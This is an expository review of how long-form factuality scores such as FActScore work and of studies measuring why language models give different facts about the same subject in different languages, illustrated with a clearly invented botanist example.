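# Cross-lingual factual inconsistency and long-form factuality scores in language models

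## How long-form factuality is scored and where languages can differ

Cross-lingual factual inconsistency means that a language model gives different facts about the same subject depending on the language of the request. Long-form factuality scores measure the share of statements in a longer text, such as a biography, that a source supports. Researchers first built these scores for English, and models usually score lower in other languages. In *Multi-FAct*, for instance, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared nine languages and found that the English texts were the most accurate and contained the most facts.

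In an invented example, a user asks a model for a short biography of a botanist named Anwara Sen. In English, the model writes: "Anwara Sen (1921–1994) was an Indian botanist. She taught at the University of Calcutta and published a flora of Assam in 1958." (A flora is a catalogue of a region's plants.) In Bengali, it writes, in translation: "Anwara Sen was an Indian botanist, born in Dhaka in 1924. She taught at the University of Calcutta and wrote a flora." The two texts give different birth years. An automatic scorer gives the English text 75% and the Bengali text 50%. The lower score could mean that the model is less accurate in Bengali or that the scorer is.

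The 50% score for Bengali could easily reflect both gaps in the model's knowledge and errors by the scorer. Better training would address the knowledge gaps. If the scorer is rejecting correct Bengali sentences, it needs to be fixed, and until then the 50% is weak evidence about the model.

### From a text to a score

Most long-form factuality scorers are decompose-then-verify pipelines. They split a text into small claims, look up evidence for each one and have a model judge whether the evidence supports it. The model that wrote the text is called the subject model. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed the best-known pipeline, *FActScore*, for English biographies.

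First, a language model rewrites each sentence of the biography as atomic claims, short statements that carry one piece of information each. Sen's English biography yields eight: she was Indian; she was a botanist; she was born in 1921; she died in 1994; she taught at the University of Calcutta; she published a flora; the flora covers Assam; it came out in 1958. How finely to split the claims is partly subjective. When Min and colleagues had people revise machine-generated claims, the revisers split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

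The next step is retrieval, in which a program searches the reference source, the text used as the standard, for passages related to each claim. The original pipeline split the person's English Wikipedia page into passages of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and took the five closest to the claim.

A second language model, the judge, then receives those passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" Lage and Ostermann (2025), who rebuilt the pipeline with openly available models in *OpenFActScore*, explain that the program looks for the first "True" or "False" in the judge's reply. Suppose Sen's English page dates the flora to 1956 and doesn't mention her teaching. The judge would mark those two claims as unsupported and accept the other six.

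The last step is averaging. For a text *y* with the set of claims *A*, and a reference source *C*, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}(C\text{ supports }a)$$

where the indicator is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. Sen's English biography gets 6/8, or 0.75. The FActScore of a model *M* is the average of these scores over all prompts *x* that the model answers:

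$$\mathrm{FActScore}(M)=\mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{score}(M_x)\mid M\text{ responds to }x\big)$$

A model that declines to write about obscure people drops its hardest cases from the average, and it may decline more often in one language than in another. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) requested 100 biographies per language from GPT-4. The model declined 27 in Spanish and 3 in Bengali, but annotators set aside 29 of the Bengali texts as irrelevant and 1 of the Spanish texts. The Spanish and Bengali averages therefore cover different sets of people.

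The definition in the 2023 paper has no length penalty. The software that goes with it does, and it guards against a model that scores well by writing one safe sentence. For a text with *n* claims, the code of Min (2023) multiplies the score by

$$e^{\,1-\gamma/n}\quad\text{if } n\le\gamma,\qquad 1\ \text{otherwise.}$$

Min and colleagues set γ to 10 by default, which they equate with roughly two sentences; setting it to 0 turns the penalty off. Sen's English biography has eight claims, so the factor is exp(1 − 10/8), about 0.78, which lowers its score from 0.75 to 0.58. The Bengali biography has six claims, so its factor is about 0.51 and its score falls from 0.50 to 0.26. The penalty alone widens the gap between them from 25 points to about 33. Most full-length biographies are long enough to avoid the penalty. GPT-4's Bengali texts, for example, averaged 46 claims in the data of Vu and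 colleagues. The software returns scores with and without the penalty, so for short answers it matters which one a study reports.

### Support and truth

A claim counts as supported if the reference source backs it, even if the claim is false, and true claims that the source doesn't back count as unsupported. Min and colleagues designed the score this way deliberately. They argue that because sources conflict, a checker should test statements against a source that readers trust rather than judge whether they are true in some global sense.

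In the invented example, Sen did teach at Calcutta, but her English page omits it. Seven of the eight English claims are therefore true, although the pipeline accepts only six. Suppose the scorer then checks the Bengali biography against Bengali Wikipedia, where Sen has a three-line page giving her nationality, her profession, her flora and the birth year 1921. It rejects three of the six claims. The birth year of 1924 is wrong, but Dhaka and the university are correct and just missing from the short page. True precision, the share of claims that are true, is 88% in English and 83% in Bengali. The measured gap is therefore 25 points, while the knowledge gap is about 4.

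Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had written about rarely mentioned people and that English Wikipedia did not support, and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books mentioned but her Wikipedia page did not. The sample is small, and the 10% applies to English Wikipedia, the largest edition. Smaller editions probably leave out more. *FActScore*'s appendices also record inconsistencies within Wikipedia. For example, on the page of Tim Fischer, an Australian ambassador to the Holy See, the text and a table gave different starting years.

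*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) likewise lists among FActScore's weaknesses that it marks some supported facts as unsupported. It contrasts FActScore with SAFE, a later method that checks each claim against Google Search results. Using a wider source makes support a better indicator of truth, though web pages contain errors too. Nobody observes true precision directly. The closest estimate in these studies comes from native speakers who can search the whole internet, which Vu and colleagues used for part of their data.

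### Where a language can enter

Eight points between the request and the final number can differ from one language to the next.

- The prompt. Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-4 translate "Write a biography of" a given person into eight languages and asked native speakers to check the result. They also had to carry each name over into other scripts. A bad transliteration can send the model to a different person, and the scorer would then count the researchers' slip against the model.
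- The subject model's recall. This is the difference that most readers of a factuality score want to know about.
- Its wording. "She taught in Calcutta" is easier to support than "she taught at the University of Calcutta from 1950", so a model that writes more vaguely in one language may score higher there.
- Claim extraction. Vu and colleagues list faults that the English original had little need to consider: claims with no basis in the sentence, duplicates, lost details and faulty grammar. Such errors are a worry in English as well. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStFact*, name inaccurate sets of claims as a weakness of earlier pipelines, together with evidence that consists of one-line search snippets.
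- Retrieval. If the search program misses the right passage, a true claim looks unsupported. In English, Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by a ChatGPT judge and traced 70% of them to passages without direct evidence. Search programs that handle Bengali less well would add to that.
- The reference source. Wikipedia's editions differ greatly in size. Shafayat and colleagues therefore checked all nine languages against English Wikipedia, which gives every text the same standard but leaves out many local politicians who have no English page.
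- The judge. It may read one language less well, or fall back on its own associations. Even in English, one judge accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although the page calls him Canadian.
- Translation, where a pipeline uses it. Shafayat and colleagues turned every biography into English before extraction. They chose GPT-3.5 for the job over services such as Google Translate, which in early trials switched a person's gender partway through a text.

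Only the second point depends purely on what the model can recall. Wording involves both the model and the scorer, because the model produces the vague sentence, but its effect on the score depends on how the pipeline treats vagueness.

### How scoring errors change the number

Write *p* for true precision, *s* for the share of true claims that the pipeline marks as supported, and *f* for the share of false claims that it marks as supported. A perfect scorer would have *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. Of *N* claims, *pN* are true, and the pipeline accepts *s* × *pN* of those. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are false, and it accepts *f* × (1 − *p*)*N* of them. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the measured score *m*:

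$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

For Sen's English biography, *p* is 7/8, *s* is 6/7 and *f* is 0, which gives the score of 0.75 above. In Bengali, *p* is 5/6 and *s* is only 3/5, which gives 0.50.

More invented numbers bring out what the equation implies for comparisons:

| Language | *p* | *s* | *f* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

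The model is equally accurate in A and B, but B scores 20 points lower because the pipeline accepts fewer of the true claims in B. In C, the model makes twice as many false claims as in A, but the judge accepts half of them, so the score is almost the same as A's. Differences in scoring can therefore produce a gap where the model's knowledge is equal, or hide a real one. Even when *s* and *f* are the same in both languages, the measured gap is the knowledge gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With A's values, a true difference of 20 points would be measured as 17.

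The equation takes the list of claims as given. If extraction invents or drops claims, *p* describes the list but not quite the text. The equation is exact only for a single text or one pool of claims, and an average over texts of unequal length can differ slightly from it.

Scores move this much when the scorer changes, even within English. Lage and Ostermann rescored biographies that ten models had written for the 2023 study. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% with a ChatGPT judge, 59.9% with a judge that combines a LLaMA model with a second statistical check, and 50.1% with their own open models for extraction and judging. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, which supports using one pipeline to rank models in English. But a comparison between languages depends on the level of the score, and a pipeline that works differently in Bengali can shift that level just as a change of scorer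 does.

The human-checked counts that Vu and colleagues published for GPT-4's biographies resemble A and B. Applying the equation to them gives a true precision near 97% in both Spanish and Bengali, with *s* about 0.74 in Spanish and 0.54 in Bengali. The measured scores were 73% in Spanish and 53% in Bengali. These figures come from one judge, one Wikipedia page per person and 32 biographies per language.

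### What weaker knowledge may mean

Even if careful checking shows that *p* really is lower in Bengali, "the model knows less in Bengali" can mean several things. The model may never have learned Sen's birth year because its training data mentioned her too rarely. It may have learned the year from English pages and give it correctly in English, but fail to recall it in Bengali. Or its recall may be unreliable, so that ten identical requests in Bengali return 1921 six times and some other year four times. Each of these can produce the same wrong year in a single scored biography, so telling them apart requires repeated questions in more than one language.

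The early English results offer some indirect evidence about facts that a model never learned. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Earlier studies had likewise found that models answer short questions less well about people who seldom appear in training data. Thin Wikipedia pages for obscure people could explain part of the drop, but probably not much of it. If one in ten of the unsupported claims about the rarest group were true, as in the sample of 30, the 16% would rise only to about 24%. Poor memory is not the whole explanation either, because PerplexityAI, which could search the web, also did markedly worse on rare people.

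Weaker knowledge can also leave *p* unchanged, because FActScore measures the precision of what a text contains, and a model that skips what it cannot recall writes a shorter text with few errors. GPT-4's biographies in the data of Vu and colleagues averaged 81 claims in Spanish and 46 in Bengali, a difference that the score itself does not reflect. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the number of claims and the refusal rate with the score. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that starts from a list of what a good answer should contain. An answer earns 1 point for each item it covers, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for an omission, and loses 2 for a contradiction. By that standard, Sen's Bengali biography could earn less for leaving out her death in 1994 and the region her flora covers. Under FActScore, the only penalty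 for leaving them out is the one the software applies to short texts.

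## The same question asked in different languages

Asking for one fact at a time avoids most of the scoring problems that come with long texts. "In what year was Anwara Sen born?" has a one-word answer, so the tester doesn't have to split a text into claims or search an encyclopedia for evidence. The tester already has the right answer and only has to decide whether the reply matches it. If the English and Bengali replies differ, the most likely cause is the subject model, although a bad translation of the question or an unexpected spelling of the answer can also be responsible.

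### Early tests and a measure of consistency

The first large tests used models that fill gaps in sentences rather than chat. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, wrote templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]" in 23 languages, inserted a subject from the Wikidata database and had the model supply the rest. The templates had to include alternatives for grammatical differences, such as the Russian for "was born", which depends on the person's gender. Accuracy stayed below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some low-resource languages such as Marathi and Yoruba. Almost half of the facts that the multilingual models recalled came out in only one language.

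Some of those failures came from the format, since a model could lose a point by filling the gap with the wrong kind of word. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) avoided this by having the model choose from a list of candidates of the right type, such as cities. It tested mBERT, a model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, in 53 languages. In 32 of them, mBERT reached less than 60% of its English accuracy on the same facts. The language of the question also biased the answers, often towards a country where that language is spoken. For "X was created in …", the most frequent answer was Japan in English, Italy in Italian, Germany in German and the Netherlands in Dutch. Taking the answer that most languages agreed on raised accuracy to 41%, from 35% with English alone.

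Jiang and colleagues measured agreement between two languages as the number of facts the model got right in both, divided by the number it got right in at least one. That measure does not count cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza later introduced RankC, which is still in use, to measure consistency separately from accuracy in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023).

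RankC needs a question with the same *N* candidate answers in both languages. The researchers sort the candidates in each language from most to least probable according to the model. For each depth *j*, they compute P@*j*, the share of the top *j* candidates that the two lists have in common. The score for the question is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\mathrm{consist}(q,q')=\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}$$

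The weights fall quickly, so the top of the list counts most. RankC for two languages is the mean over all questions.

Qi and colleagues illustrate this with the original language of *The Godfather* and three candidates. In English, the model ranks them Italian, English, Russian; in Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top answers match, so P@1 is 1. The top two share only Italian, so P@2 is 1/2, and P@3 is 1 because both lists contain all three candidates. Weighting these values by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a score of 0.88. Both top answers are wrong, since the film is in English, but they still count as consistent.

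With ten candidates, the top answer carries 63% of the weight. Two languages that always share a top answer therefore have a RankC score of at least 63%, and Qi and colleagues treat scores around that level as high. Two random orderings of ten candidates would average about 16%. The nine models they tested averaged between 23% and 32% over all pairs of 17 languages, which is closer to the random average than to 63%. Accuracy improved more than agreement with model size. From the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters to the one with 3 billion, accuracy rose from 21% to 26% and RankC from 23% to 25%.

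They also altered the 3-billion-parameter model so that, in English, it favoured the false statement that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. The change carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had fairly high RankC scores with English. In Hungarian and Greek, which had low scores, the model still favoured Apple. The experiment covered only six statements, but all six showed the same pattern.

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) define RankC the same way. The measure requires the model's probability for every candidate answer, which many commercial systems don't provide, so tests that include those systems have to compare the answers directly.

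### Equal accuracy, different facts

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and in Bengali and gets 70 right in each language. These are three of the ways that could happen:

| | Right in both | Right only in English | Right only in Bengali | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions right | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| No relation between the languages | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| As little overlap as possible | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

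If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in each of two languages, at least 40 questions must be right in both, because 70 + 70 exceeds 100 by 40. The share of questions right in exactly one language can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 60%. In general, this share is *a* + *b* − 2*c*, where *a* and *b* are the accuracies in the two languages and *c* is the share right in both. The accuracy scores alone don't determine *c*.

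Wrong answers can also match or differ between languages. In the top row, the model might give the same wrong answer in both languages to all 30 remaining questions, or a different one in each, so its answers could match on anywhere from 70 to 100 questions. Equal factuality scores in two languages are therefore poor evidence that a model states the same facts in both. The evidence is stronger when both scores are high, because a model that scores 97% in each language can be right in only one of them on at most 6% of the questions.

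### Country facts in 13 languages

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) paired 13 languages with 13 countries, such as Nepali with Nepal and Swahili with Kenya, and asked models which country a city, artist, politician or festival belongs to. The dataset is described as 10,000 facts, but it appears to contain about 800 questions, each in 13 languages. In one example, several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed in English and Swahili.

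Their three metrics start from two error rates. One, μ_a, covers questions about a country in its own language, and the other, μ_n, covers questions about it in the remaining languages. The Factual Recall Score (FRS) falls as the two errors add up, the Knowledge Transferability Score (KTS) falls as they move apart, and X-FAKT is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{FRS}=\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu_a+\mu_n+1}-\tfrac{1}{3}\right),\qquad \mathrm{KTS}=2\left(\frac{1}{|\mu_a-\mu_n|+1}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

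$$\text{X-FAKT}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{FRS}\cdot\mathrm{KTS}}{\mathrm{FRS}+\mathrm{KTS}}$$

All three run from 0 to 1. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 14 open models from 2023 and 2024, including these eight:

| Model | Errors in the country's language (%) | Errors in other languages (%) | FRS | KTS | X-FAKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4 | 9.9 | 0.835 | 0.862 | 0.848 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2 | 16.5 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
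| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0 | 22.3 | 0.677 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6 | 25.8 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.650 |
| Phi-4-14B | 12.9 | 30.2 | 0.548 | 0.706 | 0.617 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 17.0 | 45.3 | 0.424 | 0.559 | 0.483 |
| Orca-2-7B | 32.0 | 56.8 | 0.295 | 0.603 | 0.396 |
| Phi-3-4B | 42.5 | 78.0 | 0.181 | 0.477 | 0.262 |

Every model answered questions about a country more accurately in that country's own language. Averaged over models, the error rates in the high-resource group (English, Chinese, French and Japanese) were 4% for questions about the home country and 30% for questions about other countries. They were 27% and 51% in the middle group (Hindi, Russian, Arabic and Greek), and 30% and 54% in the low-resource group (Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili and Thai). Error rates differ a lot between the groups, but in each group the rate is close to 25 points higher for other countries. Within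 the low-resource group, Swahili and Turkish did comparatively well, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to the Latin script they share with English.

KTS is the weakest of the three metrics as a measure of consistency, because it compares two averages. A model that is wrong half the time in both settings gets a perfect 1, even if it gets different facts wrong in each. Orca-2-7B has a higher KTS than Mistral-7B although it makes more errors in both columns.

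The home advantage is also hard to interpret. A model that always answered with the country of the question's language would get every home question right and every other question wrong. Kassner and colleagues found this kind of bias in mBERT, and in this design it would look like local knowledge. A fairer comparison would also count how often a model wrongly names the home country.

Some errors come from the name in the question. Llama-3-70B placed Dijon in France when the question was in English, but in Hindi it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. The model evidently had the fact but failed to recognize the name in Hindi script. The model used as a judge can also introduce errors. Aggarwal and colleagues used a Qwen model for the scoring and also tried Llama-3-70B on a separate task with deliberately false premises. In that task, Llama sometimes rejected the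 supplied answer. For example, when the supplied answer was that Catherine the Great lives in India, it answered Russia instead.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Questions about countries include many famous places, which a model may have learned about separately in each language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests facts that a model probably saw in only one language. Its questions come from articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias in July 2023, such as the German page on Tobias Meister, Brad Pitt's German dubbing voice. A Gemini model wrote the questions, people checked them, and the team translated the 384 that passed into the other 11 languages. The models had to answer without looking anything up.

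Goldman and colleagues report two numbers. Overall success is the share of cases in which the model is right both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share among only those questions that the model gets right in the source language. Dividing the first by the second gives the accuracy in the source language, which the last column shows:

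| Model | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) | Right in the source language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 62.3 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 22 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 38.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 12 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 | 9 |

When Gemini 2.0 Pro could give a fact in the source language, it failed in another language about 35% of the time. The small open models, by contrast, rarely answered correctly in any language. Among Qwen 2.5 models, cross-lingual transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points.

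The averages hide large differences between languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese facts in Japanese) to 100% (German facts in Indonesian), though the German set has only 16 questions. Transfer was highest among languages written in the Latin script, including Indonesian, which isn't related to the others. It also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 79% of the time, but facts from sources in other languages transferred to Hindi only 60% of the time.

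Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash more and more help. Its transfer score was 62% with the question alone and 64% with advice to use knowledge from other languages. Naming the source language raised it to 70%, and adding the title of the article raised it to 76%. The score reached 96% when the prompt included the passage, still in the source language. So the model could read and answer from the foreign text, and its difficulty was in retrieving the fact from memory. The title also gives the subject's name in its original spelling, so part of the gain from adding it may come from identifying the right person.

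The design assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of the model's training text in that language. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can check this directly. Goldman and colleagues repeated the test with 964 questions from widely read articles and got similar results, including a transfer score of 68% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. All these figures date from early 2025, and current models may do better.

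Despite the 96%, web search would not remove the inconsistency when sources disagree. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two Wikipedia documents on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English document contained the fact, the commercial models found it about equally well whether the question was in English or in the document's language. Ki and colleagues then inserted a conflicting version into the English document. The models gave the original version 55.7 points more often when the question was in the language of the non-English document than when it was in English. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, had already found a similar preference with fictional documents. Both experiments test which source a model follows, and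 Ki and colleagues chose recent facts to keep the models from answering from memory.

### Rival national accounts

All of these tests assume that each question has one right answer, but for some questions the accepted account differs between languages. Russians honour Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, for example, while Italians honour Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 such disputes in 12 languages. They collected about 75,900 answers in June 2026 from models including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and recorded which claimants each answer named.

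| Claimant | Associated language | Named in that language (%) | Named in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Reis (telephone) | German | 65 | 51 |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71 | 59 |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Wright brothers (airplane) | English | 99 | 98 |
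| Newton (calculus) | English | 100 | 100 |

Across all claimants, asking in the claimant's associated language raised the odds of a mention by about 80%, after adjustment for answer length and other factors. Answers in the associated language were slightly shorter than the rest. As a control, Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging, whose rival claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no effect.

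The models named Marconi in nearly every answer about radio, whatever the language, so a Russian answer typically differs from an English one by adding Popov. Both answers can be entirely true, so it would be a mistake to count either as a factual error. Only 4.6% of all answers presented a single claimant as settled fact, but the share was 24% for insulin, where Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. Such an answer may mislead by omission even if the person it names deserves credit.

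Two language models did the coding. They agreed on 98.4% of the decisions about which names appeared, but no human coders checked a sample. The disputes come mostly from Western science and technology, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other subjects. Answers about disputed credit can legitimately differ in emphasis, whereas 1921 and 1924 can't both be Sen's birth year. A consistency test that mixes the two kinds of question will count some legitimate differences as failures.

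### What short answers leave out

In a short-answer test, the researcher chooses the facts, whereas a model writing a biography can leave out what it can't recall. A model can therefore do poorly on short Bengali questions and still write accurate Bengali biographies.

The model's choice of what to include also makes the texts hard to compare. The calculation with 70% and 70% works because the model answers the same 100 questions in both languages. Two biographies may have only a dozen claims in common, and they can contradict each other only on those, so texts that share very little content can still show no inconsistency. The answers about disputed inventions suggest that language affects this choice even when the question is narrow. Those answers averaged about 700 tokens, which left room to either mention Popov or omit him.

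Short tests also cover a narrower range of facts. Aggarwal and colleagues asked only for countries, while a biography contains dates, posts, publications and family ties. A model may handle some of these worse than others in a given language. It may also answer a direct question correctly but omit the same fact from a biography. For example, the model might well answer 1994 if asked in Bengali when Sen died, although its Bengali biography of her omits the year.

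## Missing knowledge, unstable answers and different defaults

When a model gives Anwara Sen's birth year correctly in English but wrongly in Bengali, it may be unable to recall the year in Bengali, or its recall may be unreliable. It may also have learned two different years and tend to give a different one in each language. Asking the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish these cases, as do experiments that change the prompt, the training or the network's internal state without supplying the answer.

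Success in such an experiment is stronger evidence than failure. If a model starts answering 1921 in Bengali after a change that gave it no information about Sen, its weights must already have contained the year. If it still fails, the weights may lack the year, or a different change might have worked.

### Asking the same question ten times

Suppose that a model answers 1921 in English 90% of the time and 1924 the other 10%. Here are two invented patterns for the same question in Bengali:

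| Bengali answers | 1921 | 1924 | One English and one Bengali answer agree | Most frequent answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 60% | 40% | 58% | Yes |
| Shifted | 40% | 60% | 42% | No |

With one answer per language, the unstable and shifted patterns look much alike. With many answers, the most common answer is 1921 under the unstable pattern and 1924 under the shifted one. The unstable pattern is unbiased error, because answers scatter around the same preference as in English, while the shifted pattern is biased error, because the preference itself has changed. Ten answers aren't always enough to distinguish the patterns, since under the unstable pattern 1921 would win a vote of ten Bengali answers only about 73% of the time, with ties broken at random.

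A mixture model extends this to a whole test. For each question, the language model gives every candidate answer a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws an answer. Let μ_s be the average scores in the source language, where the model probably learned the fact, and σ_s² their variance. The scores *z* in the target language then follow

$$z\sim\begin{cases}\mathcal{N}(\mu_s/\tau,\ \eta\sigma_s^2 I) & \text{with probability }\pi\\ \mathcal{N}(\mu_b,\ \sigma_t^2 I) & \text{with probability }1-\pi\end{cases}$$

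The top line describes unbiased error. The preferences are those of the source language, but a τ above 1 flattens them and an η above 1 adds scatter. The bottom line has a different set of preferences, μ_b. The coefficient π is therefore the share of questions with unbiased error.

Three propositions go with the model:

1. Under biased error, reducing the scatter makes the two languages agree less often.
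2. Under unbiased error, reducing the scatter makes them agree more often.
3. The more firmly a model favours one answer in the source language, the more firmly it should favour one in the target language.

The claim about biased error holds only if the highest-scoring answers differ, since two sets of scores can differ and still rank the same answer first. The proofs also show only that bounds on the agreement rate move in the stated direction, which doesn't guarantee that the rate itself does. The reasoning is still sound for simple cases like Sen's.

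The researchers who proposed this model tested it in 2025 with ECLeKTic, the set of facts from single-language Wikipedia articles, and with a version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU that mixes languages among the answer options. A question about the capital of France, for example, lists Rome in Korean and Madrid in Japanese. They collected ten answers to each question in each language, and the averaged answers in the two languages grew closer as they added samples. They estimated π at about 0.9 for ECLeKTic and 0.95 for the mixed-language exam, and concluded that missing knowledge plays a minor part at most. Agreement also rose with the model's confidence in the source language, as the third proposition predicts.

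The two estimates are weaker than that conclusion needs. ECLeKTic answers are free text, so the researchers turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their 0.9 is the share of questions for which averaging brought the two languages closer together. But averaging does that even when the bias is real. With *n* independent answers per language, average embeddings *a*_s and *a*_t, and variances *v*_s and *v*_t, the expected squared distance between the two averages is

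$$\lVert a_s-a_t\rVert^2+\frac{v_s+v_t}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If the first term is 1 and the variances add up to 1, going from one answer to ten lowers the expected value from 2 to 1.1, although the bias hasn't changed. To rule out a bias, the distance would have to fall as far as it does between two batches of answers in the same language. This is hard to check with embeddings because, as the researchers acknowledge, the same answer gets a different embedding in each language.

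The 0.95 doesn't depend on embeddings, but the formula printed for it compares only the probability of the most likely answer in each setting, subtracting one from the other. A model that answered Paris 90% of the time in one setting and Rome 90% of the time in the other would get a mismatch of zero. Either the printed formula is wrong or the estimate measures how similar the model's confidence is across settings, rather than how similar its answers are.

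Unbiased also doesn't mean correct. It means that the target language shares the preference of the source language, and that preference can be wrong.

Questions whose answer is a year give cleaner evidence, because checking whether two answers match requires neither embeddings nor a model as judge. Accuracy on these questions in the target language rose with the number of samples. With the most samples, three of four models showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the source and target languages, though this doesn't prove the two were equal. If the models had favored wrong answers in the target language, averaging more samples would hardly have improved accuracy.

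Some of the remaining bias came from the test. In the Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival, the name had become "Rock Cellar", and restoring the original name corrected the answer.

### Help from translation

The same researchers also tried to steady the answers without repeated sampling. In one version, the prompt contained the question and five translations of it. In another, the model had to translate the question into some other language before answering. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic in the source and target languages, with the gap in brackets:

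| Model | Question alone (%) | With five translations (%) | Translating first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 / 46.5 (12.2) | 57.1 / 50.9 (6.2) | 66.1 / 57.5 (8.6) |
| GPT-5 | 53.0 / 45.2 (7.8) | 52.4 / 47.8 (4.6) | 66.2 / 55.0 (11.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 / 40.5 (10.6) | 52.4 / 44.7 (7.7) | 56.8 / 47.1 (9.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 / 27.1 (11.6) | 36.3 / 30.0 (6.3) | 45.6 / 27.0 (18.6) |

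Translating before answering raised the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right in both languages from 37% to 49%, and GPT-5's share from 35% to 49%. The researchers emphasize Gemini's 12-point gain. But accuracy in the source language also rose, by 7 points for Gemini and 13 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's gap between the languages widened. The extra step evidently helps a model recall facts in any language, perhaps just because the model writes more before answering.

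Adding five translations, a more direct test of the gap, narrowed it by 3 to 6 points in all four models. In three of them, part of the narrowing came from lower accuracy in the source language, and the source-language figures are uncertain by several points.

Names seem to cause much of the loss in accuracy. When the researchers kept names in their original spelling within the target-language question, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of their lost accuracy. This fits Goldman and colleagues' finding that adding the article's title helped. However, unfamiliar spelling can't be the whole explanation, because models correctly answered a question about the Indian hill Pavagadh in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

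These results don't cover the languages in which models are weakest. ECLeKTic includes neither Bengali nor Swahili, and the researchers limit their conclusion to languages that are well represented in training data. They also don't know why answers vary more in the target language.

### Where recall fails inside the network

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and researchers can inspect its state after each one. The logit lens converts such an intermediate state into a ranking of words, as if the model had to answer at that point. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They wrote 2,862 facts as unfinished sentences, such as "The main religion in Thailand is", in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish.

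The model completed 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In those cases, the English answer typically reached the top of the ranking around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it in the last few layers. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English word came up in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it into the prompt's language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English word never reached the top.

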